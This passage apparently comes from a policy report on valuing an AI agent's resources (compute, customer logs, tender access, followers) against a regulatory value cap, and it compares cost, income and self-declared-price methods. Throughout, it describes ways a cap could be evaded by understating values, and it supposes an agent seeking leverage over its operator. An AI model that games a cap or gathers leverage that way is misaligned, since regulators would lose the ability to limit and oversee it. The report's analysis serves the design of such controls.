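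The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) shows how much the estimate depends on t, the share of staff time spent making data. It estimates total investment at £287–303 billion, or 11–12 percent of the economy's output. The two ends of the range use different time shares, one set from earlier research and the other from a business survey in 2022–23. The earlier research assumed that call-centre staff spend 5 percent of their time making data, while the survey implies 28 percent. For typists, the shares are 80 and 28 percent. Total investment is a far larger share of output than in the other countries, largely because the British definition also includes analysis, research and development, purchased software and artistic works.

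With differences that large, it may seem odd that the national total moves by less than 6 percent. Part of the explanation is that some of the total, such as research spending, doesn't depend on time shares at all. The rest is that the differences run in both directions and mostly cancel. They cancel less in smaller groups:

| Part of the UK economy | Estimate for 2024 | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|
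| Whole economy | £287–303 billion | 1.06 |
| Information and communication | £40–46 billion | 1.15 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | £360–440 million | 1.2 |
| Households that employ staff | £6.7–21 million | 3.1 |

A cap applies to one agent and one operator, so differences might not cancel out. If the operator's data came entirely from call-centre staff, the two sets of shares would give labour costs that differ by a factor of 5.6. The American list would give zero, because customer service representatives aren't on it.

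The estimate can depend even more on which spending is included than on which time shares are used. For the British public sector, switching between the two sets of time shares changes the total by about £1 billion. Leaving out research, purchased software and similar assets cuts the total by a third, from £47–48 billion to £31–32 billion.

### By-products and shared costs

Line (b) of the example is this kind of data, because the logs are a by-product of the agent's job of talking to customers. Storing and cleaning them costs $0.2 million at an invented rate of 5 cents a conversation, while paying people to recreate them would cost $8 million at an invented rate of $2 each. If line (a), the reserved compute, is worth $4.20 million, the two lines total $4.4 million with the logs valued at storage and cleaning cost, or $12.2 million with the logs valued at replacement cost. The first total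 is under the $10 million cap and the second is over it, before counting the access or the followers.

The national accounts would give something close to the lower figure. For by-products such as sales and delivery records, the Inter-secretariat Working Group counts only the resources an organisation commits to capturing and organising the data for future benefit. Santiago Calderón likewise counts such data only if someone deliberately stores or organises it for another use. An operator could therefore say it keeps the logs only in case of complaints, and value them at zero. The Eurostat-IMF task team accepts that a business may keep data for its records and realise only later that it is valuable.

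When a company deliberately spends $1 million on a dataset, it presumably expects at least $1 million of benefit, so the spending gives a rough minimum for the value. This inference fails for a by-product, because nobody weighed its cost against its benefit. The logs might show which customers are about to leave and what discount would keep them. That information could be worth far more than 5 cents a conversation to a rival, or to an agent that wanted leverage over its own operator.

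Shared costs are another problem. Suppose the operator spent $3 million on the system that conducted and stored these conversations. The operator could assign to the data only the extra cost of storage and cleaning, $0.2 million. It could split the bill equally between serving customers and making data, for $1.5 million. Or it could assign the full $3 million, since without the system there would be no conversations. All three figures are based on real spending, and no accounting principle singles out one as correct.

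### Paying the writers, or asking a model

Training data can cost far more to recreate than a developer spent on it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with virtually no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They kept the estimate low to make it hard to dispute, because they were arguing that developers should pay the people whose text they use. The text would still generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. For many recent models, it would cost more than $10 billion, although the developers collected most of their text from the web for almost nothing.

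The method ignores quality, so it undervalues careful writing. It values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing, roughly 400 times as much.

Kandpal and Raffel's figure is better evidence of what the writers might be owed than of replacement cost. Replacement cost should measure the cheapest route to an equivalent, and a developer that lost its training text could collect much of it from the web again. Their approach fits the agent's logs better, since those are private and nobody else can collect them. At the 300 words per conversation assumed earlier, each conversation takes ten minutes to type, and all 4 million take about 667,000 hours. At $3.85 an hour, that comes to $2.6 million. The $2 figure corresponds to a wage of $12 an hour.

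Synthetic data, which a model writes, lowers the replacement cost. Developers charge for text by the token, a word fragment, and a 300-word conversation is about 400 tokens. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a model could write 4 million conversations for $8,000, a thousandth of the cost of paying people to write them.

| What the appraiser counts | Line (b) |
|---|---|
| A model writes substitutes | $8,000 |
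| Storage and cleaning only | $0.2 million |
| Half the shared system | $1.5 million |
| People type at Kandpal and Raffel's speed and wage | $2.6 million |
| People recreate conversations at $2 each | $8 million |
| People write at *Britannica*'s cost per word | $960 million |

The last row is silly, although it follows from a real cost per word. The first row is a bigger threat to a cap because an operator could defend it. Synthetic conversations might well be as useful as the logs for teaching a chatbot to sound polite, but they wouldn't reveal what this supplier's customers complained about or which of them were short of money. An operator would naturally define "equally useful" in terms of training the chatbot, and a regulator worried about the agent learning about customers would have to show that it could use the logs that way.

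Synthetic data also loosens the cap over time. The UK government notes that savings from automation and AI reduce the cost-based value of data. As models get cheaper and write better substitutes, an operator could report a lower value each year for the same logs. That would leave more room under the cap, even if better models also let the agent learn more from those logs.

### Delay

Replacement cost is a sound measure of value only if money can buy a replacement, and sometimes it can't, at least not soon. Suppose the going rate for the agent's 200 reserved chips is still $2.40 an hour, but every provider is sold out for nine months. The replacement cost is still calculated as $4.20 million, yet an agent that already has the chips can do nine months of work that nobody can match by spending that amount today. Building a data centre would take even longer, and if the local grid had no spare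 power, the builder might be unable to run the chips.

Data can also take time to replace. A competitor that serves 10,000 customers a day needs 400 days to log 4 million real conversations, whatever its budget. Even typing them out would take 333 people a year, at 2,000 working hours each.

The cost of waiting for a replacement is the income or advantage the holder would lose in the meantime. An appraiser who added it to the figure would have to forecast it, which would bring back the guesswork that the cost method was meant to avoid.

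Line (c) is an extreme case because the buyer could create another login in a minute, but a rival supplier might need years to earn enough trust to get one, if it ever did. The nearest equivalent for line (d) is the price of bought followers, which is a poor measure of influence.

### What an inspector could verify

Cost is probably the easiest basis to check if the question is what the operator spent. Payroll records show how many people it employed and what it paid them, but not how much of their time went into making data. Timesheets might show that, but the operator designs them and decides which tasks count.

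The multiplier for other costs is even weaker evidence. *Data Is Not Oil, Bacon, or Gold* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that an earlier American estimate multiplied wages by 2.52 because figures for the other costs weren't available. About 60 percent of each final value therefore came from the multiplier. An inspector at a single company could get better evidence from the actual invoices, but would have to decide how to divide shared costs.

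Another problem is that receipts show past spending, while replacement cost is what an equivalent would cost now. No receipt exists for recreating the logs, because nobody has recreated them. Relying more on documents brings a regulator's estimate closer to $0.2 million. To get closer to the true replacement cost, the regulator has to rely more on assumptions about wages, quality and use.

A defender of the method can reply that a regulator should make those choices itself. National accountants already do this partly. To keep countries comparable, the Eurostat-IMF task team recommends a standard list of occupations, standard time shares and a standard service life for any country without better information. A regulator could publish a schedule that valued each customer conversation at $2, less a third for each year of age. An inspector would only have to count conversations and check their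 dates, and the operator would have almost no discretion over the figure.

The operator would still choose which logs to keep. Under that schedule, a log of a customer asking where a parcel is would count for as much as a log of a customer revealing next year's budget. An operator near its cap could therefore delete the least useful nine tenths of its logs and cut line (b) from $8 million to $0.8 million, while losing very little that the agent could use.

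## The case for expected income

Deleting the least useful nine-tenths of the logs would hardly change the income valuation in line (b) if the remaining tenth still brought in nearly all the money, whatever the deleted conversations had cost to collect. This is the main attraction of the income method. A resource matters for what it will bring in, so the appraiser estimates that and ignores what went into making it.

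The method also suits a cap set in money, since income is the money a resource brings in. It may be the only usable method for line (c), access to one buyer's unpublished tenders. Comparable sales and replacement cost are little help in valuing that access, but a supplier that sees tenders early should win more of them, and an appraiser can try to estimate the extra profit.

*International Valuation Standards*, the International Valuation Standards Council's rules for professional appraisers, supports this up to a point. It gives the income method significant weight when buyers would care mainly about earning power, or when reasonable forecasts exist but good comparables don't. If future income is very uncertain or hasn't started, appraisers may still use the method but should consider whether another one can corroborate the answer. It's hard to see which other method could corroborate a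 valuation of the tenders.

### What the tenders are worth

The appraiser forecasts the income for each year, decides how many years it will last and discounts each amount, since money that arrives later is worth less and may not arrive at all. With a discount rate r and a life of n years,

value = income₁ ÷ (1 + r) + income₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + incomeₙ ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Suppose that seeing the tenders adds $0.5 million a year to the supplier's profit (another invented figure). If the access lasts two years and the rate is 30 percent, the first year's income is worth $0.38 million today and the second year's $0.30 million, so line (c) comes to $0.68 million. If the same login brings in the same yearly income for ten years and the rate is 10 percent, line (c) comes to $3.07 million.

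| Useful life | Rate of 10% | Rate of 20% | Rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $0.87 million | $0.76 million | $0.68 million |
| 5 years | $1.90 million | $1.50 million | $1.22 million |
| 10 years | $3.07 million | $2.10 million | $1.55 million |

Useful life affects the estimate more than the discount rate does here. At a 10 percent rate, extending the life from two years to ten multiplies the estimate by 3.5, while tripling the rate to 30 percent on two-year access reduces it by only about a fifth. If a regulator could set only one of these numbers, it should probably set the useful life.

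The forecast matters at least as much, because the value is proportional to it. If a pessimist expects $0.25 million a year and an optimist $1 million, line (c) could be from $0.34 million to $6.14 million. With the reserved compute at $4.20 million and the logs at $2.6 million, the low figure gives a total of $7.1 million, which is under the $10 million cap, and the high one gives $12.9 million, which is over it. Neither total includes the followers in line (d).

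### Isolating the income

The $0.5 million itself comes from a comparison with something that didn't happen. In the with-and-without method, the appraiser makes this comparison explicit by forecasting the holder's income with and without the resource and taking the difference.

Suppose the buyer awards 40 contracts a year, each worth $1 million in sales and $100,000 in profit to the winner. The supplier wins 15 if it sees the tenders and would win 10 if it didn't, so access brings in an extra $0.5 million in profit a year. An inspector can confirm the 15 from the order book, but the figure of 10 is a guess, and an operator who put it at 13 would cut line (c) by 60 percent.

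The other common variant, relief from royalty, values a resource by what the holder would have to pay to use it if somebody else owned it. The appraiser multiplies the relevant sales by a royalty rate and treats the avoided payments as income. On $15 million of sales, a 1 percent royalty gives $150,000 a year and a 3 percent royalty gives $450,000. Sales are easy to check, but the rate normally comes from similar licences, and nobody openly licenses access to confidential tenders.

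Both variants also work for data. In *Valuing Data*, a paper for the IVSC, Konialidis suggests using with-and-without when the data is the main source of income, and relief from royalty when the data only supports another main source, such as technology. Whoever values the agent's logs has to decide which case applies. Konialidis also warns against counting the same income twice, because data usually earns money in combination with other assets.

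That warning matters for a cap because a cap adds the lines together. If the supplier needs both the tenders and the logs to win its five extra contracts, taking away either one loses $0.5 million a year. The with-and-without method then assigns the full amount to each line, so the total counts it twice. The total can also be too low. If an agent has two logins that show the same tenders, removing either one loses nothing, so each is valued at zero. An operator could therefore lower its total by acquiring a duplicate login. Valuing the two logins together fixes this, but the inspector has to know that they overlap.

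### Arguing for a low figure

An operator could defend the low end of the range for line (c) without saying anything false, because the buyer can cancel the login at any time or start publishing its tenders earlier. But some logins go unnoticed for years. Konialidis notes that tax authorities already have similar disputes with companies that move customer data to low-tax countries, over how much the data contributes and how fast it loses value.

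An operator can also deduct the risk of losing access twice. Suppose that each year the buyer has a one-in-five chance of ending the access, in which case that year's income and all later income are lost. The expected income is then $0.4 million in the first year, $0.32 million in the second and so on. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 10 percent, it is worth $1.28 million. If the operator also raises the rate to 30 percent "because the buyer may cancel", the value falls to $0.79 million. An outsider who saw only the final forecast and the rate might not notice the double deduction.

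Proposed rules would make this harder. IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) would require an appraiser to give evidence for the discount rate and evaluate whether it captures the risks in the forecast. One suggested check is whether the forecast shows the average of all outcomes or only the most likely one. In the example, the most likely outcome in any single year is that the access survives, so a forecast of the most likely outcome would show $0.5 million, and a higher discount rate might then be fair.

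The draft also requires the appraiser to check how accurate management's earlier projections were. That should expose an operator who habitually forecasts too low, but new access has no earlier projections to check, and correcting the forecast afterwards comes too late for the year in question. Market data don't settle the rate either. Deloitte's *Inputs to Valuation Techniques* acknowledges that the risk adjustment other market participants would want may be hard to determine, because the inputs might not be observable, and suggests looking at similar recent transactions, industry practice and past settlements. A regulator would find little evidence of any of these kinds for tender access.

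### Suharto's health

Economists have measured the value of access by finding events that suddenly removed or created it. Such events let them observe the case without access, which an appraiser otherwise has to imagine. Most of this research concerns political connections, which aren't the same as being able to see a company's tenders, but it is probably the best evidence available on what insiders gain.

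Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, studied 79 companies listed in Jakarta while President Suharto ruled Indonesia. Consultants had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 on how far their profits depended on political connections. Rumours about Suharto's health unsettled the stock market six times between 1995 and 1997, and Fisman compared the companies' share returns each time. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so its fall on bad news about Suharto is a kind of income valuation of the company's connections. Investors with money at stake make this valuation, and it doesn't require the company's own forecast.

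In all six episodes, the more dependent companies did worse. The estimated gap between the top and the bottom of the scale ranged from about 1 to 4 percentage points. Fisman checked whether these companies reacted more to bad news in general, and found no such pattern in the days after Indonesia floated its currency in 1997.

But a rumour only makes a president's departure more likely, so the falls understate what the connections were worth. Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would drop if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20 percent. He put that figure into the estimated relationship and got a gap of about 23 percentage points between the most and least dependent companies, roughly six times the largest gap in any actual episode. He warned that this inference was "quite far out of sample".

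Citations of Fisman's result tend to omit the warning. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), for example, describes the result as showing that the connection accounted for 23 percent of firms' value on average. An appraiser looking for a precedent could easily copy the figure without the warning.

Fisman found no systematic link between dependence and share returns when Suharto did fall, in May 1998. Riots, a collapsing currency, very thin trading and a successor who was Suharto's ally all made a clean result unlikely, but the only real departure still can't confirm the 23-point estimate.

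### Geithner's appointment

Acemoglu and colleagues studied access that appeared suddenly. On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would be the next US Treasury Secretary. Among 603 listed financial firms, they compared those connected to Geithner with the rest. They measured connections in three ways: meetings in his official diary, shared board memberships and similar personal links, and a head office in New York.

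Connected firms gained about 6 percent relative to other financial firms by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12 percent after ten days. They underperformed in January, when Geithner's tax problems threatened his appointment. That reversal is good evidence that investors were reacting to Geithner and not just to other events in November.

One such event was a government rescue of Citigroup, announced the same weekend. To keep it from distorting the result, the economists excluded the 10% of firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. This removed the largest banks and left only 12 firms connected through meetings and 8 through personal links in the main comparisons.

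The size of the gain also depended on what counted as a connection. Over the first full day, firms connected through meetings gained about 3.5 percent on average and those with personal links 8.8 percent, after allowing for differences in size, profitability and debt. Being based in New York made no clear difference. When the economists estimated the effect on the median instead of the average, the first-day gains were no longer statistically significant, so one or a few firms may have pulled the average up.

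Geithner was also unusual. Firms connected to Paul O'Neill, John Snow, Henry Paulson and Jack Lew showed no such gains when presidents nominated them for the same job, and shares in Goldman Sachs fell when Paulson, its chairman, was nominated. An earlier study put the value of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues think Geithner's connections mattered because the crisis gave the Treasury unusual discretion, and officials in a hurry turn to people they know. That seems plausible, but it makes the estimate hard to reuse. An appraiser in October 2008 who relied on past Treasury Secretaries would have valued a connection to Geithner at about zero, and one who later applied Geithner's figure to Lew would have overvalued the connection.

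### Lobbyists who lost their senator

Lobbyists provide a more direct measure, because American law requires reports of what clients spend on them. Many used to work for members of Congress. Critics say they sell their connections, while lobbyists often say they sell expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by following former Senate staff before and after the senator they had worked for left office, which ended the connection without changing their expertise.

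When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists connected to that senator immediately fell by 24 percent. *The Power of K Street*, by the same economists, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice and reports that it lasted at least three years. Connections to more senior politicians were worth more. Revenue also fell in a small group of cases where the senator's exit was unexpected, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This helps rule out the possibility that clients were leaving anyway because both the senator and the lobbyist were in decline.

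This is close to a with-and-without valuation, and it replaces a guess about yearly income with a measurement. The valuer still has to choose a useful life and a discount rate. At $177,000 a year, the connection is worth $0.24 million over two years at a 30 percent discount rate and $1.09 million over ten years at 10 percent. The three years are how long the loss lasted, while the useful life of an existing connection depends on how long the senator will stay in office. The $177,000 is also revenue before the lobbyist's costs.

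More importantly for a cap, it measures what clients paid for access, not what they gained from it. A client might pay a lobbyist $50,000 for help with a rule change that saves the client $5 million. The fee would be a poor guide to the power of an agent that had the same connection and used it for its own benefit.

Later work found gains rather than losses. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) compared lobbying firms whose staff left for government jobs with similar firms. Revenue at the firms whose staff left rose by 36 percent, or about $320,000 a year, mostly because existing clients paid more. The gain was about 40 percent for a connection to a congressional office and 20 percent for one to a government agency, and it varied substantially over time. According to *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023), firms' revenue also rises by 10 to 20 percent when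 former officials join without registering as lobbyists, so access can raise revenue even when the person who has it isn't named in any public filing.

### From many firms to one login

Together, these studies are good evidence that access can have value even when nobody sells it. They also give a regulator some idea of when to expect that value to be high, such as when the official is senior or has wide discretion.

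An appraiser can't use these studies to predict what one holder's access will earn. In Fisman's combined analysis, a company's political dependence and the severity of the rumour explained only about 8 percent of the variation in returns. The average effect was real, but most of the movement in any one company's shares had other causes. The researchers also chose their events after they had happened, whereas an appraiser has to produce a figure before anyone knows whether the buyer will cancel the login or announce its largest contract in ten years.

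A regulator could still use an average as a fixed rule. It might presume that access to a customer's tenders accounts for a quarter of the profit on sales to that customer. The supplier in the example makes $1.5 million a year on its 15 contracts, so the rule would set the income from access at $375,000 a year and value it using a fixed life and discount rate. The operator could no longer choose a convenient forecast. But the rule would overcharge suppliers who never look at the tenders and undercharge those who depend on them. It would also value the access at zero if the supplier sold the customer nothing, even if its agent read every tender.

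### Agents that don't seek money, or wait

That last case shows the main objection to the income method, which is that it counts only earnings when an agent may want something else. If the agent reads the tenders but never uses what it learns to bid, the supplier's profit doesn't change and line (c) is worth zero. The figure is the same whether the agent ignores the information, leaks it to embarrass the buyer or keeps it as leverage. A cap exists partly because nobody is sure what an agent's goals are, so if we value its resources as though it wants to make money, we leave out the cases that worry a regulator most.

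Waiting has a similar effect. Suppose the agent could use its access once, for a gain of $5 million. If the forecast is that it will do so in a year, the access is worth $4.55 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. If the forecast is five years and the rate is 30 percent, the access is worth $1.35 million. In either case, the agent could act tomorrow. Discounting makes sense for an investor, who would rather have the money sooner, but a regulator wants to know what the agent can do now.

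Uncertainty also lowers the figure, as it does under the accounting rules. The IVSC draft notes that a wide spread of possible outcomes may call for adjusting the discount rate, usually upwards. Access that will probably yield nothing but might yield something enormous would therefore be valued lower because of the same spread of outcomes that makes it dangerous.

Defenders of the method can point out that an operator applying the accountants' fair value rules couldn't get a low figure just by promising that the agent will leave its access unused. Under the IFRS Foundation's standard, the holder's intention to keep an asset is irrelevant, and the value depends on what other market participants would assume. This deals in principle with an agent that waits to use its access, but the appraiser would still have to forecast what a typical supplier would earn from such access, with no typical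 supplier to observe.

Avoided costs can also count, since the IVSC standards include cost savings in the income method. If seeing the tenders lets the supplier skip 25 hopeless bids a year that would have cost $10,000 each to prepare, it saves $250,000 a year. Over ten years, discounted at 10 percent, that adds $1.54 million to line (c). The cost of preparing a bid is fairly easy to check, but the number of bids the supplier would otherwise have made is another hypothetical that the operator has to guess.

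The expected income method can value an agent's ability to act, even if the agent never uses it. Appraisers call this ability an option, and IFRS Community's *Valuation Techniques (IFRS 13)* lists option pricing models among income-method techniques. Unused access would then have a positive value, which is necessary for it to count toward a cap.

For an option on a listed share, though, the appraiser can look up the share's price and measure how much it fluctuates. There is no such data for what an agent might do with the tenders, so the appraiser would have to list the possible uses and estimate the probability, timing and payoff of each. If one appraiser expects a 1 percent chance of a $5 million opportunity and another expects a 10 percent chance of a $50 million one, the first values the option at $50,000 and the second at $5 million, before discounting. If the use that matters is leverage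 over the buyer, the appraiser must also estimate the dollar value of that leverage to an agent that doesn't want money.

Valuing the options adds more unobservable inputs to the income forecast, the useful life and the discount rate. Under the IVSC draft, a valuation would not be acceptable if its significant inputs are inadequate or can't be sufficiently justified. An appraiser who leaves the options out can meet that standard more easily, and will usually report a lower figure.

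## The case for making the holder name a price

An operator usually knows more about what its resources are worth than an inspector could find out. Valuing them by comparable sales, replacement cost or expected income leaves the two arguing over facts only the operator can see. Economists who study taxation have suggested letting the holder of a resource declare any value it likes, but requiring it to pay a charge in proportion to that value and to sell to anyone who offers the declared price. This discourages the holder from overstating the value, which would increase the charge, or understating it, which would risk losing the resource.

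The holder can then name any price, but a false one can be expensive. The rule also works for agents that want something other than money. An agent that valued its access to the tenders as leverage would ask a high price for that access, even if the leverage never earned any money. If the operator names the price, however, the price reflects what the operator wants, and the operator may not know what its agent wants.

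### Athenian estates and Latin American farms

Ancient Athens made rich citizens pay for warships and festivals. A man chosen for one of these duties could escape it by naming someone richer (Todd 2003). If the other man claimed to be poorer, the challenger could insist that they exchange all their property, and would then perform the duty himself. So a rich man who falsely pleaded poverty risked ending up with the smaller estate. Historians know of many such challenges but of no completed exchange. Perhaps the threat was enough to deter false claims, though rich Athenians could also hide wealth by burying their coins.

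The modern version comes from the economist Arnold Harberger, who presented it at a 1962 tax conference in Santiago. Owners of farms and homes would declare their property's value in a public record and would have to sell to any bidder who paid, say, 20 percent more. Harberger (1965), in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, called the scheme "simple and essentially foolproof". Lawyers disliked forcing people to sell, but Harberger replied that owners who declared the price at which they would sell shouldn't mind getting 20 percent more.

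That margin lets owners declare too little. Someone who values a farm at $120,000 can declare $100,000 and never have to sell at a loss. A regulator could correct for this by counting every declaration at 120 percent.

*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) drops the margin and extends the rule to most kinds of property. Posner and Weyl cared less about revenue than about owners who hold out for too high a price and so block sales that would benefit both sides. This is a large legal change. Fennell explains in a review of their later book that an owner can ordinarily refuse any offer, whereas a weaker form of legal protection lets someone else take the property at a price. Posner and Weyl note that horse racing already has a similar rule. In a claiming race every horse is for sale at a fixed price, so an owner who enters a good horse against cheap ones may win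 the race but have to sell the horse at that price.

### The best price to declare

Suppose a resource is worth v to its holder, who declares a price p. F(p) is the chance that no buyer offers p, and each declared dollar costs the holder m, for example in tax. The holder receives p if a buyer comes and keeps something worth v otherwise, so it chooses p to maximise

p(1 − F(p)) + vF(p) − mp

Raising p by a dollar earns the holder an extra dollar if there is a sale, which has probability 1 − F(p), and costs m either way. It also loses the buyers who would have paid p but no more. The density f(p) measures how likely such a buyer is, and losing one costs the holder p − v. At the best price the gains and losses balance:

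1 − F(p) − m = (p − v)f(p)

which rearranges to

p − v = (1 − F(p) − m) ÷ f(p)

The holder declares the true value v only if the charge m equals 1 − F(v), the chance of a sale at that value. If the charge is lower, the holder declares too much, and if it is higher, the holder declares too little.

Weyl and Zhang (2016) prove a version of this result in *Ownership of the Means of Production* and explain it by treating the tax as a purchase. The holder in effect buys back a share m of the resource from the government at the declared price, while offering to sell all of it to others at the same price. If the probability of a sale is greater than m, the holder wants a high price. If the probability equals m, the holder gains nothing by moving the price away from v.

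Suppose v is $5 million and buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to $10 million. With p in millions of dollars, F(p) = p/10 and f(p) = 1/10, so the best declaration is p = 7.5 − 5m.

| Charge per declared dollar (m) | Best declaration | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.5 million | 25% |
| 0.5 | $5 million | 50% |
| 1 | $2.5 million | 75% |

A charge of 0.5 makes this holder declare truthfully, but not others. With the same buyers and charge, a holder who values the resource at $2 million declares $3.5 million, and one who values it at $9 million declares $7 million. Weyl and Zhang acknowledge that no single rate makes every owner truthful, but in their simulations a tax equal to the average chance of a sale is still nearly as good as possible at moving assets to the people who value them most. That result is less reassuring for a cap, because the holders who declare too little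 are those who value the resource most, and a regulator would worry about them first.

The charge also discourages owners from improving what they hold. In an example from Posner and Weyl, spending $75,000 would raise an asset's value by $100,000, but a 30 percent tax would leave the owner only $70,000 of that gain, so the owner doesn't make the improvement. At 10 percent the owner keeps $90,000 and goes ahead. For this reason Weyl and Zhang recommend a tax of about half the rate at which similar assets normally change hands, or roughly 2.5 percent a year, and accept that owners will declare somewhat too high a value. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) later applied the idea to licences for public resources such as radio spectrum and fishing rights. Both side effects could be acceptable in a cap on an agent's holdings, because declaring too high a value errs on the safe side and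 the cap is roughly meant to discourage the agent from making its holdings more valuable.

### What Taiwan's landowners declared

Taiwan tried something close to this for land, following an idea from Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic. According to Lam and Tsui (1998), in *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture*, a 1954 statute provided for a tax on the declared value of land and gave the government, but not private buyers, an option to buy at that value.

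Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, studied the declarations that owners made between 1954 and 1977. Most declared less than market value, mainly because the chance that the government would take their land was much lower than the tax rate. The formula predicts this when m is greater than the chance of a sale. At a tax rate of 1.5 percent, an owner who lowered a declaration by NT$200,000 saved NT$3,000 a year. The owner would lose money on average only if the chance of the government buying the land at the lower price was more than 1.5 percent a year.

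In the early years the chance may have been close to zero. Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964), an article in a government magazine, reported that purchases at declared value had not gone ahead "because of technical difficulties". The legislature amended the law that year. If an owner declared less than 80 percent of the official assessment, the government could either buy at the declared value or charge tax on the assessed one. The owners' response was remarkably uniform:

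| Declaration in 1964 | Share of declarations |
|---|---|
| Above the official assessment | 0.87% |
| Equal to it | 34.55% |
| 80 percent of it | 64.44% |
| Below 80 percent | 0.14% |

About 99 percent of the declarations were therefore either the official figure or the lowest figure that carried no risk. A regulator could learn almost nothing from them about what the land was worth to its owners. Under the present rules, set out in Kaohsiung's booklet *Land Value Tax*, owners may declare between 80 and 120 percent of a value that the local government posts. If they declare less, or nothing, the tax office uses 80 percent of the posted value. Owners still declare, but somebody else has to value the land first, which self-declaration was supposed to make unnecessary.

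Defenders of Harberger's rule can fairly say that Taiwan never tried it, since only the government could buy. Owners were responding rationally to a weak threat of purchase. But the case suggests that a government may leave a power of forced purchase unused, which matters for any resource whose only likely buyer is the regulator.

A lottery might make the threat more credible. Under a scheme in *Taxation and Valuation*, the owner of commercial property posts a price and pays about 2 percent of it in tax each year. Each year there is also a 2.5 percent chance that the tax authority auctions the right to buy the property at that price. If other people would pay the property's full value, cutting the posted price by $100 saves the owner $2 in tax but costs $2.50 on average in the lottery. Bidders would need to look only at the few properties up for auction, so the scheme could work for assets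 that nobody normally shops for.

### From a tax to a cap

None of this work concerns a limit on what an AI agent may hold. The argument below is this report's own extension of that reasoning to a value cap.

A value cap involves no tax, but when the cap binds, each declared dollar uses up room that the agent could fill with something else. So m becomes the gain from one more dollar of room, which economists call a shadow price. If that gain were 10 cents a year, a truthful declaration would require a 10 percent chance of a sale each year at the true value, and a lottery with odds of 2.5 percent would be far too weak. Selling the resource doesn't free up the room, because the agent then holds the price in cash, which also counts toward the cap.

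A government chooses its tax rate, but nobody chooses m under a cap. It depends on how much the agent is trying to hold, and the regulator can't observe it. Suppose an agent under a $10 million cap holds nothing but compute contracts, each worth $5 million to it, and each contract faces the same spread of buyers as before. The agent picks the best declarations that fit under the cap:

| Contracts | Worth to the agent | Each declared at | Total declared | m |
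|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | 0 |
| 2 | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | 0.5 |
| 4 | $20 million | $2.5 million | $10 million | 1 |

With two contracts, the agent's declarations happen to be true. With four, it holds twice what the cap allows, but its declared total still complies. Each contract then has a 75 percent chance of going to a buyer, so the agent keeps only one on average. The cap still limits the agent's holdings to some extent despite the false declarations, but only because buyers can take contracts at the declared prices.

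Those buyers may be missing when they matter most, because some of the most likely buyers of an agent's compute are other agents with caps, and an agent that has reached its cap can't buy anything. If many agents approached their caps at the same time, m would rise for all of them while the chance of a sale fell, and both changes would push declarations down.

The rule breaks down completely when nobody can take the resource. F(p) is then 1 at every price, and the holder's payoff reduces to v − mp. If the cap binds, the best declaration is zero, however much the resource is worth to the agent, and if it doesn't bind, every declaration gives the same payoff.

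### Compute

The rule suits reserved compute best. Earlier, an operator used plausible deductions to lower the value of line (a), the 200 reserved chips, from $4.20 million to $2.52 million, and an auditor would have had to contest them one at a time. Under forced sale, the operator can still declare $2.52 million. But unless the deductions were sound, anyone who could rent out the same chips at $2.40 an hour could then make up to $1.68 million by buying the contract.

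The rule also works during shortages, when the replacement-cost method works poorly. When every provider is sold out for nine months, an agent that depends on its chips has a reason to declare a price far above the going rate.

The rule works only if the contract is transferable. Otherwise a supplier and an operator could defeat it with a clause forbidding resale, so the regulator would have to override such clauses. Some suppliers would have reasonable grounds to object, for instance if the new customer was a bad credit risk.

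Posner and Weyl also note a risk of collusion when there is only one plausible buyer. The holder and the buyer then have reason to agree that the holder will declare a low price, with the buyer promising to pay more if it ever buys and taking a share of the tax saved. Posner and Weyl think such deals are fragile, since the buyer can break the promise and take the asset at the low price. But a cloud company that expects years of business from the operator might well keep its promise. An open market with many bidders makes the problem much smaller.

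A forced sale could also interrupt the agent's work halfway through, and a competitor might buy the chips solely to cause that interruption. The operator can protect itself by declaring a higher price, but that leaves less room under the cap.

### Data

For the logs of 4 million customer conversations in line (b), the threat of a sale is weak because the seller may keep a copy. In the formula, v stands for what the holder loses in a sale. Suppose the logs are worth $5 million to the agent. If it keeps a copy, it loses only its exclusive hold on them, worth $1 million, and its best declaration at m = 0.5 drops from $5 million to $3 million. The regulator could order the seller to delete its copies but would struggle to check that it had, and a model already trained on the logs would keep much of what it had learned.

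Buyers also can't judge the logs without reading them, and once they have read them they have less reason to pay. An operator that described its data vaguely could expect few offers, so declaring a low price would be safer.

Another objection is privacy, because a right for anyone to buy the logs would let strangers buy the private information that customers gave the supplier. A regulator could restrict sales to approved buyers, but every restriction reduces the number of bidders.

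### Access and influence

The agent can't lawfully sell its ability to see the tenders in line (c), and a regulator that forced a sale would be ordering a breach of confidence. The payoff for line (c) is therefore v − mp, and an agent at its cap would declare that line at zero.

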